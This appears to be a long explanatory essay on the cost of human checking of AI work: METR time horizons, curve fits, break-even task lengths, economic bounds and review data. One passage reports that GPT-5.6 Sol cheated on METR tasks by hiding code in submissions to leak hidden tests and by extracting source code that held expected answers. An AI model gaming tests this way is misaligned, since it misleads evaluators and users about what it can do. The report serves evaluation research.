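Reviewers' effort is better spent on the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose a company can identify the riskiest fifth of its 1,000 outputs, and they contain 16 of the 20 errors. Then 8% of the outputs reviewers check contain errors, instead of 2%. If that raises their catch rate to 75%, they catch 12 errors for $2,000, compared with 10 for $10,000 when they check everything.

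The saving depends on how well the company can tell which work is risky. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes go out without human review, and that engineers who release risky changes without requesting review lose the freedom to release unreviewed changes until their record improves.

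Of the ways to help people check AI output, colour-coded warnings have the best evidence from a trial with a recent language model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each case, based on the average judgement of three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

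The rating takes only a few AI calls per case. But the trial can't separate the rating's effect from that of the benchmark figure, and half of the cases contained an error, so warnings were correct far more often than they would be in a clinic. A green light on a wrong answer might make physicians less careful than they would be with no light. The method uses AI models to review answers and show people where to look, so it can only be as good as those models.

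Forms that make reviewers give a reason for approving have much weaker support. Bainbridge noted that factories had long made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing them. Making people wait before they answered didn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect in Wolfe's experiments. Better explanations from the AI don't reliably help either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

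A form might work better if reviewers couldn't complete it without doing the check. For example, it could require a lawyer to copy the sentence in each cited case that supports the brief, or a programmer to give an input that the existing tests don't cover and the result of running it. For a brief that cites 25 cases, this would take most of the six hours the lawyer needed to read them. Filling in a box marked "reason for approval" takes ten seconds, and a reviewer in a hurry will probably write the same thing every time.

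## How does the cost of checking grow with the length of the task?

Checking costs more for longer tasks because each attempt contains more work to check and the AI fails more often, so someone has to check more attempts for each success. If a task twice as long needs twice as many attempts, and each takes twice as long to check, checking costs four times as much, while a person would charge only about twice as much to do the task. The task length at which the AI stops being worthwhile depends on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Most of the evidence on that comes from METR's time horizons.

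### How METR measures a time horizon

The test suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a particular kind of script. One of the longer examples that Kwa and colleagues give is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. If it has no reliable time for a task, a researcher estimates one.

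An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate the success rate at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to interpret this number. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. The AI has an even chance of success across tasks of that length, but not on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one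 each.

### How many attempts does a long task need?

If t is the length of a task and h is the AI's 50% horizon, METR estimates the success rate as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving this for t gives the length of task that the AI completes at any chosen success rate:

h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

If attempts are independent, as in the simplest version of the cost model, a user needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success. On METR's curve that is

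1 + (t/h)^β.

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Setting p to 0.8 in METR's formula gives an 80% horizon of h(1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is one fifth as long as the 50% horizon, β is about 0.86.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simpler curve. He assumed that an AI has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, measured by the time a person would take. An AI with a 50% chance of completing one day's work then has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, and the average number of attempts is 2^(t/h). Ord offered this as a rough description of METR's data, and it fitted about as well as METR's curve did at the time.

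| Length of task | Average attempts, METR's curve | Average attempts, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 horizon | 2 | 2 |
| 2 horizons | 2.8 | 4 |
| 5 horizons | 5 | 32 |
| 10 horizons | 8.3 | 1,024 |

The two curves are equal by definition at a task length of one horizon, then separate quickly. If an attempt costs 3% as much as a person, as Redwood Research estimated for tasks at the AI's horizon, eight attempts at the longest task in the table cost about a quarter as much as the person, and a thousand attempts cost about 31 times as much as the person.

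### Which curve fits better?

The assumption of a constant failure rate has lost support, partly because Ord himself changed his mind. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts last, which lets the failure rate change as the task goes on. The average number of attempts becomes 2^((t/h)^κ), and κ = 1 gives Ord's original curve. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model he tested, so a model's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task.

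His estimates for the best models were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for people. One explanation is that people are better at noticing and correcting their mistakes as they go. Ord had already seen a hint of this in METR's records. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. If their failure rate had been constant, they would have succeeded less than 1% of the time on the 12-hour tasks. But he pointed out that those records mix people of different ability. If some people fail quickly and others hardly ever fail, the group's failure rate will drop over time even if each person's stays constant.

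In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted Hamilton's result in February 2026, largely because every model had a κ below 1. This makes long tasks look more achievable than Ord had thought. With κ at 0.6, a task ten horizons long takes about 16 attempts on average, compared with 1,024 if κ were 1.

Choosing between Hamilton's curve and METR's is much harder. Hamilton's curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for the other seven, and a further test slightly favoured METR's. METR also compared about a dozen ways of drawing the curve. It left out one family of similar tasks, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. A version of METR's curve that uses the same β for every model made the best predictions. Hamilton's curve and METR's standard one did about as well as each other.

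No task in the data behind these comparisons takes a person more than 30 hours, which is 2.5 horizons for an AI with a 12-hour horizon. At that length, METR's curve gives 3.2 attempts and Hamilton's gives 3.3, a difference too small to matter. At ten horizons, METR's gives 8 and Hamilton's gives 16, but a task that long would take a person 120 hours, four times as long as the longest task in the data.

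The same multiple of the horizon may also represent different increases in difficulty at different lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard tasks are for AI without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. These estimates predicted results better than METR's method did, which is a reason to distrust any single β.

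### Retrying a long task

The average number of attempts also depends on why the success rate is low. METR's curve gives a 12% success rate on tasks ten horizons long. That means about eight attempts per success if the AI has a 12% chance on each task, but not if it always succeeds on 12% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Ord noted that such a mixture would also produce a falling failure rate across a set of tasks, so a favourable curve could come from a few easy long tasks rather than from an AI that gets steadier as it works.

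METR's figures for GPT-5 show how much this matters at a single horizon. If the AI always completes 30 of 90 tasks, never completes another 30 and has an even chance on the rest, its first attempts finish 45 on average. Of the 45 left, 30 are impossible for it, and a second attempt finishes about 7 or 8 of the other 15. The success rate falls from 50% to about 17%, almost exactly the rate for second attempts in Huang's records of coding agents.

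When an attempt costs 3% of what the person charges, a first try is then worth making if checking it costs less than 47% of that charge, and a second try only if checking it costs less than about 14%.

### Adding the cost of a check

The longest task worth giving to the AI is the one where its success rate has fallen to the break-even rate, which is the combined cost of an attempt and its check divided by what a person would charge for the task. This calculation doesn't require attempts to be independent. The table assumes that an attempt costs 3% of the person's charge, that the check never errs, and that the reviewer earns as much per hour as the person who would do the task. It uses a κ of 0.6 for Hamilton's curve.

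| Time to check, as a share of the time to do the task | Longest worthwhile task, METR's curve | Hamilton's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 57 horizons | 15 horizons | 5 horizons |
| 5% | 17 | 9 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 20% | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

These figures are illustrations. With a 12-hour horizon, 57 horizons is about 680 hours, or 17 weeks of full-time work, and tests that stop at 30 hours don't establish an AI's success rate on tasks that long. The limit also depends heavily on β. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimates a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth as long. This gives a β of about 0.6 and raises the limit with free checks from 57 horizons to more than 300, which is hard to believe.

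But the choice of curve matters much less when checks take longer. When a check takes 20% of the time a person would need to do the task, the three curves put the limit between 2 and 4 horizons. At 50%, they all put it just under one, and Opus 4.6's flatter curve moves it only from 0.87 to 0.82 horizons. A user whose checks take that long would do best to give the AI only tasks shorter than its horizon, whichever curve is right.

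The time spent checking grows faster than the length of the task. If an AI has a 12-hour time horizon on METR's curve and each check takes 20% of the time a person would need to do the task, a 12-hour task needs two attempts and 4.8 hours of checking. A 60-hour task needs five attempts with 12 hours of checking each, so checking takes as long as doing the task would. Doubling the task to 120 hours more than triples the checking, to about 198 hours.

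By then the price of computing hardly matters. If an attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge and checking it costs 20%, checking makes up 87% of the total cost. Free computing would then extend the limit on METR's curve only from 4 horizons to 5.

### Do longer tasks take longer to check?

METR's 228 tasks don't show how checking time grows with task length, because software scores them, and the 20% and 50% figures are assumptions. GDPval measured review time, which was 27% of the time the tasks took. At 27%, the limit is about 2.7 horizons on METR's curve and 1.7 if the failure rate is constant. But the 27% is an average over tasks of about a day, and the share could be quite different for a month's work.

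When a proof checker or a thorough set of tests does most of the checking, a person may need about as long to approve a large result as a small one. Sumner supervised the translation of Bun for 11 days, under 2% of the three years he thinks engineers would have needed. If a check always takes two hours, then with a 12-hour horizon and METR's curve, the AI loses money on tasks shorter than about 2.7 hours, because a person could do them in little more time than the check takes. It saves money on longer tasks, up to about 50 horizons, nearly the same limit as if checks were free.

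The share could also rise with length, because the parts of a long piece of work have to be consistent. A report with ten sections has 45 pairs of sections that might contradict each other, and a report with 20 sections has 190. Reviewers don't compare every pair, so they will miss some contradictions. A reviewer who spends the same time on longer work gets less assurance from it, as with the documents in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, and misses more errors.

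Users can avoid much of the growth by checking the work in stages. Suppose a 120-hour task divides into equal pieces, and the AI redoes each piece until it passes the check before starting the next. The table uses the same 12-hour horizon, METR curve and 20% check as before. Its last column adds half an hour to every check for the reviewer to recall where the project stands.

| Number of pieces | Length of each piece | Hours of checking | Hours of checking, with half an hour extra per check |
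|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 hours | 198 | 203 |
| 10 | 12 hours | 48 | 58 |
| 20 | 6 hours | 37 | 53 |
| 40 | 3 hours | 31 | 57 |
| 120 | 1 hour | 27 | 94 |

Dividing the task into 20 pieces cuts the checking by about three quarters. Smaller pieces save a little more, until the added interruptions outweigh the savings from fewer attempts. In this example, the best piece length is about half the AI's horizon.

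Checking a long task in pieces works only if someone can divide it sensibly and judge each piece before seeing the whole. METR chooses tasks that nobody can trivially split, such as finding a series of faults in a complicated system where fixing each one reveals the next. The person who divides a task does part of the work by dividing it, and pieces that pass separately may not fit together.

### What are the current horizons?

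In January 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 3 hours to about 12. GPT-5's was 3 hours 34 minutes, and the first GPT-4's was three and a half minutes. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. If the curve keeps its shape and people check at the same speed, each doubling doubles the limits on the length of worthwhile tasks.

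But the estimates depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. METR had just added 73 tasks and removed 15, and this change, along with some random variation and new testing software, raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had lengths based on timing people, and the rest were estimated. METR later calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

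In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It also examined how other choices affected the figure for Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

| How METR calculates the horizon | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
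| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors in lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, better results on short tasks produce a shorter horizon because of how METR's curve fits failures. The AI occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve can fit these failures only by falling more gently everywhere, so it extends further into long tasks. METR considers the adjustment for errors in task lengths very uncertain. It also thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of the statistical choices. Most of the alternative statistical choices give horizons within the published confidence interval.

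In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few long tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a further problem. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this OpenAI model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

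| How METR treats attempts that cheated | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Based on other benchmark results and the long-run trend, METR believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR tested the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

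As the top and bottom rows show, a user who trusted the tests alone would have accepted the cheating attempts and concluded that the AI could do tasks more than 20 times as long as it can without cheating. To exclude those attempts, METR uses software to flag suspicious runs and then has several people examine them. So even a benchmark with automatic scoring needs human checking once the AI learns to get around it.

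METR published another update in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on work related to AI research, and its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

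### Horizons in everyday work

Companies' records of their own work suggest much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

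Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures like these to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. He blames the need to use tasks that software can score, because these tend to be clear-cut rather than messy. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. METR would accept part of this, since Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But they also found that scores on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates.

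Part of the gap may come from whose time each organisation counts. METR counts the time of professionals who don't know the project, like new employees or freelancers. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on a small set of METR's internal software changes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour horizon in contractors' time would be 40 minutes to 2.4 hours in maintainers' time, close to OpenAI's figure. The ratio is probably smaller on METR's suite, where the tasks are self-contained and knowing a project helps less.

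A company that plans to use AI should therefore compare the time needed for checking with the time the work would take the person who would otherwise do it. Two hours of checking is only 17% of a contractor's 12-hour task, so using the AI looks worthwhile. But if an experienced colleague could have done the task in 2.4 hours, checking takes 83% as long as the work, and the AI would have to succeed more than 83% of the time to be worth using, even if its attempts were free.

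### Can users delegate tasks shorter than the horizon?

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original time horizon paper, disputed several conclusions that people draw from it, including that they can hand an AI any task shorter than its time horizon. He replied that tasks where errors are costly and hard to detect may need a success rate above 98% before automating them is worthwhile.

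The cost model shows how a requirement that high can arise. Suppose a person would do a task for $100, an AI attempt costs $3, and an error costs $5,000. If nobody can check the result, the AI saves money only if its average loss from errors is under $97, so it has to be right more than 98% of the time. On METR's curve with β at 0.86, an AI with a 12-hour horizon reaches 98% only on tasks of about eight minutes or less. With a perfect check that costs $10, the same AI would be worth using on a 12-hour task and on much longer ones.

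Kwa also warned that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI automates. The AI may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. If a person used to step in ten times a week for half an hour and now steps in five times for 45 minutes, the time spent helping falls by only a quarter. The cost of checking also limits the gain. With the 12-hour horizon, METR's curve and a 20% check, using the AI for a six-hour task costs about 36% of the person's charge. Doubling the horizon to 24 hours reduces this only to about 30%, and an AI that never failed would still cost 23% if somebody checked its work.

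Kwa thinks that to estimate how much faster people work with AI, researchers need to measure the time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, none of which is included in a horizon. Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an AI operates a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

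Users who can't check an AI's work would most like to know its 99% horizon, but Kwa says present test suites can't measure it. He estimates that doing so would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole 228-task suite contains. Nearly all of those tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% had broken tests, even a perfect AI would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Ordinary benchmarks are far from that standard. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, at least 16% of the problems have flaws.

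Extending a curve to 99% is unreliable because the curves disagree most at the extremes. For an AI with a 12-hour horizon, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, METR's curve with β at 0.86 gives 3.5 minutes, and Hamilton's with κ at 0.6 gives under 40 seconds. Ord found that Hamilton's fitted curve gave a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than METR's. He slightly prefers Hamilton's curve because it seems more plausible to him, but he thinks the data don't show which is right.

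It is also uncertain what an AI with a long horizon could do. Kwa points out that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. None of the 228 tasks in the suite includes conversation with a person, so the results can't show which is true.

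## Does human checking limit what AI can add to the economy?

Suppose an AI does all of a person's work for free, but the person still has to check the result, which takes 30% of the time the work used to take. Someone who spent ten hours on each report now spends three hours checking each one, so they can produce about 3.3 times as many. In general, if checking takes a share s of the original working time, output per person can rise to at most 1/s times its old level, however good the AI is.

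In GDPval, review took 27% as long as the tasks themselves, which would put the limit at 3.7. Failed attempts need checking too, so the limit halves if the AI succeeds half the time. Even so, a limit of 3.3 allows a very large change, since output per person takes about 60 years to rise 3.3-fold at 2% growth a year.

For a whole economy, the limit depends on the mix of work. Suppose checking takes 5% of the original time for half of all work and 50% for the other half. If people want both kinds in the same proportions as before, and workers can move between them, output can grow to at most 1/0.275, or about 3.6, times its original level. The limit is higher if people are happy to have much more of the easily checked work.

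The bound also leaves out the time people spend deciding what they want. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that even perfect automatic checking wouldn't remove this time, because being able to recognise a correct output doesn't tell anyone what to ask for. If instructions take 5% of the original time and checking takes 30%, the work can go at most 2.9 times as fast. If checking took no time, the limit would be 20 times.

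All these figures are based on the assumption that people check the same things at the same points as before, and that nothing can replace the human checker. Companies can reorganise the work, hand the checking to software or skip it, so the bound applies to one way of working and is not a final limit on what AI can add to the economy.

### When AI gets cheaper and checking doesn't

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu model what happens if the cost of AI work keeps falling but the cost of checking it doesn't. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) They line up all tasks from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate. In the simplified version of the model, the cost of having AI do task i is

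c_A = i/K,

where K stands for the computing power and knowledge available to the AI. Companies use AI wherever this is less than the wage, w. If w is 1 and K rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the share of tasks that AI does more cheaply than people rises from 40% to 80%.

The cost of verifying a task is

c_H = wt/S.

Here t is how long it takes to find out whether the result is good, which may be milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for an investment in a new company. S is the verifier's experience. Companies verify a result only if this cost is below their verification budget. K doesn't appear in this formula, so more computing makes AI work cheaper to produce but not cheaper to verify.

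The paper defines the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, AI can do 40 cheaply and people can afford to verify 50, including 30 of those 40. The gap is −10 percentage points, but companies still have a reason to use AI on the ten tasks that nobody will verify. If AI improves until it can do 80 tasks cheaply, and the 50 that people can afford to verify include 45 of those 80, the gap is 30 points and 35 tasks go unverified. The paper treats the unverified tasks as the source of risk and the gap as a rough measure of it.

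People's ability to verify AI's work may also decline. In the model, they gain experience through ordinary work or deliberate practice and lose it over time. If AI takes over half of the work they learn from and they don't practise in some other way, their experience eventually halves and the cost of verifying doubles. Experts may speed this up because their corrections become training data.

The paper predicts that companies will knowingly deploy unverified work. Suppose checking a task costs $40, and errors in unchecked work cause an average of $50 of harm per task. A company that pays for all the harm saves $10 by checking. But if half of the harm falls on other people, skipping the check costs the company only $25, so it saves $15 while everyone together loses $10. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that Catalini told an interviewer, "if we do not invest in verification, we're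 accumulating hidden risk". The paper warns of a "Hollow Economy" in which measured output soars but much of it has little use.

The prediction about incentives is convincing, and it applies to any company that can pass on the cost of its mistakes. The conclusions about the whole economy depend more on the model's setup. In its equations, unverified AI work adds nothing to production even when it is right, which is too pessimistic for reliable systems. In the worked example, an AI that was right 95% of the time cost $28 per task without checking, including the losses from its errors, compared with $100 for a person.

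The paper also claims that verification strictly caps the value AI can create, but its equations are less strict. They combine human judgement with verified routine work so that more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. If the two count equally, a hundredfold increase in verified AI work raises effective labour tenfold, and there is no ceiling. Growth in the model eventually stops because unverified work that misses its purpose wastes resources in proportion to the number of AI agents, while output grows more slowly than the number of agents. How soon that happens depends on the share of unverified work that is bad. That share tends to rise as the measurability gap widens and to fall when people spend more time on oversight, but the strength of the first effect is an assumption.

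### Does checking have to stay human?

The claim that verification depends on scarce human time is partly true by definition. When software can do a check, as with a unit test, Catalini, Hui and Wu reclassify it from verification to ordinary work that AI can do, so only the checks that need humans still count as verification. The important question is how quickly those remaining checks shrink, and it can't be answered from the definition.

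The authors consider using AI to check AI, which in their equations gets cheaper as computing grows. They expect shared blind spots to create false confidence, so they multiply the rate at which AI drifts from what people want by a penalty they assume is much larger than one. The problem is real, but the size of the penalty is a guess. The AI-led review of SWE-Bench Pro missed about a fifth of the broken tasks that engineers found, which is poor for a final check but still useful.

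Some of the delay in finding out whether work is right isn't caused by people either, as with the shop's forecast of winter coat sales. Companies already accept such forecasts from employees without verifying them, relying on track records and on the employees' wish to keep their jobs. An AI with a good enough record could be trusted in the same way, if it stayed in use long enough to build one.

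The supply of human checking can also grow, at least for a while. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, found that ICLR, a large AI conference, has kept up about four reviews per paper since 2021. But reviews have become shorter since peaking in length in 2022, and reviewers say they are less confident, so each review may now be worth less.

Gan gives a formula for the share of outputs that get a check when human capacity is limited:

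m + (1 − m)V/(κG).

Here m is the share of checking that software can do, V is the human time available, G is the number of outputs and κ is the human time each one needs. The checked share can't go above 1. In Gan's example, software does 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so the checked share is 60%. If the number of outputs doubles, the checked share falls to 40%. To get back to 60% without more human time, software would have to be able to do about 47% of the checking. So automatic checking has to expand quickly to keep up with AI, though it doesn't have to be complete.

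The evidence that AI is already reducing the supply of future checkers is weak. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. Gan's test of employment at entry age found no effect, although it couldn't measure hiring directly. Even if companies are hiring fewer juniors, the number of senior workers won't fall until those juniors would have become senior, so Gan's prediction about the supply of checkers is untested.

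### Could AI be a better referee than author?

The economist Tom Cunningham expects checking to get much cheaper. In his December 2025 essay, he grants that language models make papers easier to write, but suggests that they "may be relatively better referees than they are authors". If so, an unknown researcher with a good result could show that it is good without relying on a reputation.

His argument depends on whether the referee is judging an internal or an external quality. Human judgement decides internal qualities. For example, whether a leaflet about a new drug is easy to read depends on its readers, and an AI that has learned from many human judgements can estimate their answer from the leaflet alone. External qualities depend on facts about the world, such as whether the drug works, which people can find out only by giving it to patients, not by reading the leaflet. Cunningham expects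 reputation to matter less for internal qualities and more for external ones.

Many documents need both kinds of check. The sample checklist in his essay has boxes for readable writing and for accurate factual claims. An AI can judge readability from the text alone, but its check of the facts is only as good as the records it can look up. A report on a bridge may be clear and consistent, with correct arithmetic, and still be wrong because the steel has corroded since the last inspection.

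Cunningham also explains why cheaper checking and cheaper AI work increase each other's value. Suppose each new idea has a 10% chance of being worth $100 and is otherwise worthless, and that someone pays to check ideas one at a time until a good one turns up. If ideas are free, the average gain is:

| Number of ideas available | Each check costs $1 | Each check costs $8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 | $2 |
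| 10 | $59 | $13 |
| 50 | $90 | $20 |

Going from one idea to ten adds $50 when checks are cheap and $11 when they are expensive. If a check costs more than $10, no idea is worth checking, so an AI that produces a million ideas adds nothing.

AI can also make checking harder. Readers often take polish as a sign of care, since people who check their facts tend to fix their spelling. Once anyone can produce polished text without effort, polish becomes a much weaker sign of care, and readers have to judge the substance or rely on the author's reputation. Whether AI makes checking easier overall depends on whether it becomes good at judging substance faster than it removes clues like this one.

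Cunningham calls his formal models "very hasty", and he doesn't measure how well AI referees work. The NeurIPS experiment gives his suggestion some support, because the AI reviewer was better at finding flaws in the papers than the agents were at avoiding or fixing them.

Cunningham and Catalini's group agree on more than it seems. Both think that tests and formal proofs make work easy to check, and that results which take a long time to appear will stay hard to verify. They disagree mainly about work that a skilled reader could judge from the document itself, for example by checking whether a contract is consistent or an argument is logical. This is a large part of office work, and evidence on AI reviewers should settle the disagreement within a few years.

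### One check for several steps

Even if people remain the only checkers, they don't have to check every step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, called a chain, each output can go straight into the next step, and the person checks only the last one.

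Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, collects data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI might do the three middle steps as one chain, leaving the data scientist to check the draft. Adding another step to the chain doesn't add another check, though it makes the whole chain less likely to succeed. It can therefore be worth giving AI a step that a person would do better, because having a person do it would split the chain and add another check.

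The 1/s bound depends on how many steps each check covers. Suppose a job has five one-hour steps and each check takes 18 minutes. If a person checks every step, checking takes 30% of the original time and the limit is 3.3. If one check covers all five steps, checking takes 6% and the limit is about 17, provided that the AI always succeeds.

Chains also explain why gains can come suddenly. Suppose three consecutive steps each take a person 30 minutes, and any check takes 40 minutes whether it covers one step or all three. Using AI for a single step never saves time, because the check takes longer than the work. With one check for all three, the person spends 40 minutes checking each attempt instead of 90 minutes doing the work. If the AI's attempts are independent and it has to get all three steps right, this saves time once its success rate on each step passes about 76%.

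Below that point, improvements in the AI change nothing. Above it, the best arrangement switches abruptly from no AI to AI on all three steps, but the time saved grows gradually from near zero to 35 minutes at a 90% success rate. A company that reorganises only when the AI reaches 90% will see its output on these steps jump by 64% at once, and a forecaster watching only that output would have seen no progress until then.

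The model's weakest assumption is that a check takes the same time however long the chain is. If the AI collected the wrong data at the second step, the final report may still look sound, and the data scientist has to go back to the data to find the mistake. If each extra step adds 10 minutes to the check, the check in the example takes 60 minutes and the AI needs a success rate of 87% per step instead of 76%. When early mistakes aren't visible in the result, a single check at the end may be little better than none.

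To test the model, the researchers combined a US government list of the tasks in each occupation, human ratings of which tasks AI could do, and data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. They found that the steps people give to AI tend to come one after another. When the steps AI could do are scattered through an occupation, people use AI for fewer of them. People are also more likely to give AI a particular kind of step in occupations where they give it the neighbouring steps. These findings fit the model, but GPT supplied the order of the steps, and the data don't show whether people check only at the end of a chain.

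If the model is right, human checking limits AI less in some jobs than in others of equal difficulty. Lecture preparation groups research, slides and examples together, so a teacher could check them all at once. Tutoring mixes the same activities with constant responses to the student, so a tutor could hand less of the work to AI at a time.

### How would anyone know whether the limit is binding?

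If checking limits output, people should spend a growing share of their time on it. The companies that Chen and Stratton studied had 14% more of their employees reviewing code after adopting AI agents, which is consistent with this. The US economy as a whole shows little sign of such a shift yet. Gan scored all 19,265 tasks in the government's list by whether they consist of doing work or judging it. White-collar occupations that mostly involve doing work have grown more slowly than other white-collar occupations in every period since 2012, and the trend didn't change after 2022. Much of the difference in growth reflects differences between broad families of occupations, so AI may not be the cause.

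A falling share of time spent on review could mean that checks have become more efficient or that people have stopped doing them. The share of work that goes out unchecked helps distinguish the two, and several 2026 studies measured it for open-source software.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests had no recorded review. That figure alone doesn't show the unverified deployment Catalini's group predicted, because projects differ in how much they review anything. In projects with pull requests from both people and AI, 29% of the AI-written ones had no review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. Many of the reviews came only from other AI systems. The figures imply that people reviewed about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

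People reviewed AI-written and human-written pull requests differently, though. About a quarter of their comments on the AI-written ones were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on the human-written ones. Projects may also reject or ignore a pull request without reviewing it, so the share of pull requests that go unreviewed overstates how much code projects accept unchecked.

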